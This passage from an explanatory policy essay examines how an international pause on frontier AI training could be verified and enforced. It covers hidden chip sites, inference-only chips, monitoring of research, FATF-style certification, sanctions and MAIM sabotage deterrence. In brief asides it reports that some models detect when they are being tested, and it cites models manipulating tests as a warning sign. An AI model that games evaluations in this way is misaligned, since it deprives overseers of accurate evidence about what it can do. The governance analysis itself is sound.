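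But a project that passes a limit may still be far from building something dangerous. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes setting limits so far below the danger that a cheat would probably be caught before reaching it. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If dangerous abilities begin at 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, a site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years after breaking the limit to reach them, which gives whistleblowers and spies a good chance to expose it. A site with 10,000 would need only about 290 days. However, nobody knows where the danger begins, so negotiators can't calculate how much time a limit would provide.

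Better algorithms shorten that time. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a job that would take a hundred H100s 79 years today would take them 290 days a little over four years from now. Faster chips would allow an even smaller hidden site.

A pause could make a small hidden site more valuable. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. While that growth continues, a site that stays the same size quickly falls behind the leading developers. If a treaty stops that growth, the site can catch up.

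Using more computing when a model answers (inference) can also replace some training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. Each answer then costs more, which matters to a company with a billion users but much less to a government that wants a few weapon designs. None of the existing training thresholds the paper reviews comes with a duty that depends on inference.

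**Distributed training.** The table assumes that a cheat keeps all the chips together. Training has usually required this because the chips exchange so much data, but newer methods let separate groups of chips work for longer between exchanges. A hundred groups of 100 H100s, working together at half their normal efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, and no single site would look unusual from space.

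Spreading the chips out also creates risks for the cheat. If each of 100 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery within a year, the chance that inspectors found at least one would be 99%. More sites mean more staff and more deliveries, so Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and chip registries to remain useful even when satellites are not. Having more sites helps inspectors less if the sites belong to a government that can keep outsiders away from all of them.

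### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed changing the chips so that most of this monitoring would be unnecessary. Under their "hardwired pause", which would last about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models but cannot train new ones efficiently. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus.

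Training a model and using it to write answers, called inference, place different demands on a chip. To write each word, the chip reads through the model's stored weights but does little arithmetic with each one. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, report that the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip are less than 10% busy during inference. A chip with plenty of memory but little capacity for arithmetic could therefore be good for inference but poor for training. Training also has to change the weights repeatedly, which a designer can prevent by building one model's weights permanently into the circuits.

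Such chips already exist. In August 2026 the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Canadian company that makes them. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that the chips run their model faster and more cheaply than general-purpose chips. Their weakness is that each new model needs new hardware. Customers mind this now because models go out of date within months, but would mind much less during a ten-year pause.

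Holliday says inference-only chips would also stop AI systems from improving themselves by training successors. Fithian's main argument for the plan is that it would only have to catch cheating on a large scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, five months of training would come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need four years to match that, and longer to go beyond Astra.

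The plan has several weak points, some of which its authors acknowledge:

- **Existing chips.** Millions of chips that can train are already in use. Inspectors would have to find and watch nearly all of them until they wore out or owners replaced them, so the plan still depends on the search for hidden chips. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking what those chips do will take time to become reliable.
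- **Reading a prompt.** Before a model writes an answer, it processes the user's question and any attached documents, and this stage needs a lot of arithmetic. Stratechery observes that chips built for training suit every stage of inference for this reason. A chip with too little arithmetic to train would also be slow at reading long documents.
- **Determined states.** Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, and MIRI thinks a government might manage to train on some of them, though inefficiently. Designers would have to block training deliberately, and outside experts would have to try to break the block.
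- **Frozen models.** If users discovered a dangerous fault in a model built into millions of chips, its developer could add filters around the model but could not retrain it.
- **Monopoly.** The developers of the approved models would face no new competitors for a decade, so governments might have to regulate their prices.

The paper also says that how long a pause could last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. That rate matters more than anything else on the list. If efficiency kept tripling every year, as it has recently, the compute needed to match Astra would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade. A hundred H100s could then train an equivalent model in less than three days. Improvement would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but existing models could still help with research. A ten-year pause therefore needs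 some way to limit research as well as training.

### Watching research

AI research is harder to find than a data centre because much of it fits on one machine. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would not require owners to declare them.

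Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A secret laboratory running only small experiments would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas were worth using, and the extra chips would make it easier to find.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research, and groups them by what they watch.

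| What inspectors watch | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | AI that reviews code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, screening of what users ask models to do |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

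Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to uncover secret projects, and neither needs new technology. Governments could reward informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher in an authoritarian country might value asylum for themselves and their family more than money.

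For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and alert a human inspector only if it found signs of forbidden work, which would protect most trade secrets. Another would screen people's requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Both could miss violations, since users might disguise their requests and the reviewing system might make mistakes. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the system reviewing code was given all of it.

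Scher also values checking the training code at monitored data centres. Suppose a secret laboratory with 50 chips invents a better way to train models but needs thousands of chips to use it fully. If it tries to use a declared data centre, reviewers can notice a method that no one has published or registered. The check would not catch a laboratory that has enough hidden chips of its own.

Some of the other mechanisms are much weaker. Companies could have five or more employees from different departments sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would be cheap but would not stop a company determined to cheat. Lie detectors are unreliable, though a suspicious result might justify a closer look. Testing models for unexplained improvements would miss any model that its developer kept secret, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

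A ban might work partly by discouraging people. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A drop that large would make a great difference to the hardwired pause. If progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would improve threefold in ten years at 10% of the old effort, instead of 59,000-fold. A hundred H100s would then need more than a century to match Astra's training.

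Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of researchers to keep track of, and warns that the tools for doing so could also help a government spy on scientists it dislikes or suppress legitimate research. This risk is small for whistleblower schemes but large for monitoring software on researchers' computers, especially under a regime that controls the inspectors.

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Close surveillance of AI systems would be easier to justify than close surveillance of people, but a secret project could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allowed. It would need few employees, so there would be fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult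 problem for a ban on research, because a project that no longer needed human experts could continue with chips alone.

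## What could be done about violators and states that never join?

After a forbidden AI project is discovered, other governments still have to persuade or force its owner to give it up. Their options range from withdrawing benefits to bombing a data centre. The milder options work best on states and companies that depend on trade. The harsher ones might stop a weak state, but nobody could safely use them against the United States or China.

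### Benefits worth losing

The mildest penalty is the loss of benefits that members enjoy. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, members could keep their chips under supervision, and the coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. Such benefits are well suited to persuading a small state that profits from lax rules. If it earns $2 billion a year by hosting banned developers, access to models and computing worth $3 billion a year would make it better off if it stopped. Because it hosts those developers openly, the other members would know when to end the benefits.

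A state that cheats in secret is harder to deter. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss is half of the $3 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is less than a secret gain of $2 billion. Benefits matter even less to a country that makes its own chips and models. Giving North Korea thousands of chips as a benefit would be dangerous, because it could leave the agreement and keep them. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks as a possible remedy. The chips would need continued approval from several members, so a departing state's chips would stop working. Today's chips are not secure enough for this to work against a determined government.

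Rewards are also less effective when a rival offers similar ones without conditions. In July 2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organisation with 38 member countries. Ramos, in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, describes it as a platform for spreading AI in the developing world. It will also invest in infrastructure and transfer technology. The United States has its own partnerships, and Ramos cites a Reuters report that the State Department is preparing to press its partners to choose a side. If neither side makes safety a condition of membership, a country can get the benefits without accepting any limits.

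### Certifying governments

Exclusion from trade is a stronger penalty. In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026), who studies AI governance at Oxford, proposed an international body that would set safety standards and certify governments that write them into law. The standards might forbid models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict oversight. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains run through a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or their best models. Trager thinks governments could create the body within months by a declaration at a summit, whereas a binding treaty on the pace of AI has little chance at present.

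The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. According to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud*, more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's 40 recommendations, and they assess each other in periodic reviews. FATF may put a country that falls short on its "grey list", with an agreed plan of reforms and deadlines. It reviews the country's progress several times a year and sends a team to confirm the reforms before taking it off the list. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a separate blacklist.

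FATF cannot fine anyone, so its power comes from banks. FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* calls them FATF's "unofficial market enforcers". A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer may face fines in the billions and lose the partners it needs to clear payments in dollars. Banks therefore tend to charge more for business with grey-listed countries and to avoid blacklisted ones.

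Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, or $7.6 billion for a $100 billion economy. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found little sign that listing reduced international bank flows. Listing does seem to change laws. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. AMLP Forum reports that FATF has removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the list.

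But a country can pass a law and do little to apply it. FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, but 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated low or moderate on how well their banks and businesses prevented financial crime. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that launderers could use AI to find and exploit the countries with the weakest systems.

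A serious problem for Trager's plan is that a government could pass every required law and then tell its officials to leave a favoured developer alone. Trager counts it as an advantage that anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards by reading its laws, without sending inspectors, but the laws wouldn't show whether officials enforced them. To see what developers do, the international body would collect data from the companies that rent computing power to them, and leading developers would share information directly. This would reveal much more about a start-up that rents its chips than about a government laboratory or a company like Google that trains models in its own data centres.

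The body could begin without the United States and China, because both rely on foreign supplies such as Dutch chip-making machines, German optics and South Korean memory. Other countries could also use their markets as leverage. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on tests before release and independent audits. If a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earned 30% of it in those markets, exclusion would cost it $15 billion a year. That is ten times the maximum fine the Commission could impose on it under the EU's AI Act for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

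Exclusion would also hurt the countries imposing it, because their own hospitals and companies would lose the model, as British ones did during the American shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Still, a threat of this size could sway any company with many foreign customers, as well as the small states that host such companies. It would not sway a military laboratory that sells nothing, and it would do little about a developer that gives its model away, because customs officers cannot stop people from downloading it.

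### Sanctions and chip embargoes

Broader sanctions hurt parts of an economy that have nothing to do with AI. Under the draft treaty, a member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. Members could also freeze assets and refuse visas. However, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s needs only about three days to pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the accused state could finish the run before its explanation was due.

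A chip embargo works even more slowly, because it stops new purchases but leaves a country with the chips it already has. A state with 100,000 H100s could reach even the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in 290 days despite an embargo. The embargo would hurt later, as those chips wore out and other countries bought faster ones. It is therefore most useful against a country that has not yet built up a stock of chips.

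Sanctions against a large economy are expensive for the countries that impose them. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, estimates that cutting ties with China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. He adds that China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China, which gives a threat of sanctions some force. But China can retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the two governments soon negotiated a truce.

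Sanctions are most likely to work against countries that import their chips and depend on trade, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. They are less likely to work against an isolated regime, which has little trade left to lose. Sanctions also have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes already under way.

### Sabotage and force

The draft treaty lets any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, from hacking a training run to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The attacker needs credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence. It must use no more force than necessary, publish its reasons, and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Scher and colleagues base this right on self-defence under the United Nations Charter. Many lawyers would object, since the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed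 attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other's justified attacks, but that promise would not bind states outside the treaty.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would threaten such attacks even without a treaty. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.) They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They assumed that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, so rivals would not wait for it to finish building one. They also assumed that rivals could detect such a project in time to disrupt it, and that the leading country, knowing this, would hold back.

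Attacks would start with covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. To reduce the risk of war, governments would explain in advance what would provoke each step, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that deterrence needs a red line that rivals can monitor and that anyone pursuing the forbidden goal must cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But companies automate research gradually, so there may never be a point when an attack is clearly justified, and once the automation is complete there may be little time left to respond.

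Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because automated research takes place inside a company and is harder to notice than a blackout. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy would usually know less.

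Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. That is true of the largest sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with tens of thousands of H100s, and a saboteur has to know where to strike. Under MAIM, states would use the threat of attack to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible until the state making it can see its target.

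Sabotaging an AI project may only delay it, because developers can go back to the last good copy they saved during training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. MIRI's essay also describes war games in which American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

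Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even effective sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses the same thing that a successful attack would destroy. If an attack has an 80% chance of success, a state that carries on still has a 20% chance of winning the race. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the AI project, such as the state's power stations or armed forces, which would make a wider war more likely.

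Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if no one had written a theory about it. But a government that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary accident for an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists the difficulty of identifying an attacker among MAIM's flaws. Hendrycks and Khoja say identification isn't needed because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who carries it out. This answers the worry about deterrence, but a sabotaged state could still retaliate against the wrong country.

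MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

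In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates three probabilities for the case in which the United States leads: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance for all three. These are one analyst's guesses, and they are not fully independent, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down.

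MIRI would keep deterrence but set the threshold for an attack much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Rivals can see these more easily, and attacking them would leave more time before anyone built superintelligence. Force could probably stop a medium-sized state outside the agreement that had a few large data centres and no nuclear weapons, though the strikes on Iran show that an attacker may lose track of what it failed to destroy.

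### When the violator helps to run the agreement

The United States and China would run the draft treaty's Executive Council by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself. An appeal to the UN Security Council would also fail, since both have a veto there. A standards body that gave them permanent seats and decided by consensus would have the same weakness. Excluding them would not solve the problem, because together they have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

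FATF faces a similar difficulty with the United States, which it was evaluating in March 2026. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* describes the evaluation as an important outside check on a government that is leaving many international bodies. Bullough's *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy* points out that the Trump administration has broken an American promise to make shell companies more transparent. FATF has grey-listed Bulgaria and Croatia but never a G7 country. Even if it listed the United States, few banks could stop dealing in dollars. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

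The remaining option is reciprocity, in which each country threatens to resume racing if the other breaks the limits. This threat needs no vote. It is also believable, because in the simple game-theory models a country does better by racing if its rival races.

Reciprocity works if the cheat cannot gain much before the other country responds. Suppose a secret site runs 10,000 H100s for six months. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with more than a million H100-equivalents, could do the same amount of computing in less than two days, so a country that had kept its large data centres could catch up quickly in computing. This favours leaving chips in place under inspection over destroying them, although it also lets a country break out of the agreement faster. The threat of responding in kind is much weaker if the secret project has discovered a better training method or built a model that can do its own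 research, because the rival might not know how to use its chips as effectively.

Racing again would also endanger the country that carried out the threat, so it is a poor answer to a small breach. Arms control offers examples of both all-or-nothing and limited responses. The United States left the INF Treaty over Russian cheating, giving up the limits altogether. When Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, the United States withheld some of its own data in return. Russia did not resume sharing, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

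Wagman, who used to chair FATF's risk group, proposes a pact between the United States and China that would make small responses to violations easier. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs and on which work to slow or pause when the signs appeared. The signs would include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing. The countries would need to agree only on the catastrophes they both want to avoid, not on values or a permanent speed limit. If one failed to pause when it should, the other could resume the matching work and leave the rest of the pact in place.

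Most of these signs would appear inside AI companies. Wagman acknowledges that evaluators there cannot by themselves reassure a rival government, and that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be for cheating to carry enough risks and drawbacks that each government preferred to comply. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, would start with only a technical exchange on testing and risk reduction, without reciprocal concessions. That should be easier to agree on, but it would give neither country a way to respond to a breach.

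Scher and colleagues mention a harsher form of reciprocity in which each country could permanently shut off the other's large declared clusters with a built-in kill switch. A country with a million declared H100s and 10,000 hidden ones would risk losing 99% of its computing power by cheating. Neither country would need the Council's approval to use the switch. But either could use it in an unrelated crisis, such as a conflict over Taiwan, and a hacker who gained control of it could do enormous damage. Neither government is likely to accept such a switch while its hospitals, banks and armed forces rely on the same chips.

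Without such a switch, reciprocity would probably deter small breaches and those the other country would discover quickly. It will not deter a government that expects a secret lead of a few months to decide the race permanently, because its rival would have no later chance to punish it.

### People whom no penalty deters

Lost trade or the threat of an air strike will not deter a group that wants a catastrophe. Governments can still deny it the means to cause one, slow it down and limit the damage.

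Keeping chips from such a group makes it harder for the group to train a dangerous model, but this protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. Running a model that someone else has trained also takes far fewer chips. Governments and developers therefore have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish before anyone releases its weights.

Delay is more useful against small groups than between great powers. A six-month setback may not discourage a state that hopes to win a race, but it gives police more time to find a small group and software companies more time to repair the flaws the group might exploit. Anthropic had a similar purpose when it gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations that defend software.

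The third measure is hardening targets so that an attack does less harm. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, hospitals can store protective equipment, and power companies can keep manual controls that work without a network. Suppose two independent safeguards each stop 90% of the attacks that reach them. Only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but a group that can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper to use than to defend against. Attackers may also get capable models before defenders finish strengthening their defences.

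Several researchers at RAND nevertheless think policy towards states should rely more on resilience as well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a surprise attack less attractive because they could survive it. Similarly, a country whose economy and AI industry could withstand an attack would have less reason to fear coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. RAND adds that resilience matters more as AI accidents grow more severe and spread more easily between systems.

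Protecting hospitals and power grids threatens nobody, but protecting AI projects can conflict with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But poor security also makes it easier for criminals or a hostile sect to steal a model. Developers could ease the conflict by guarding the model's weights closely while keeping the data centre's buildings and power supply visible and within a rival's reach.
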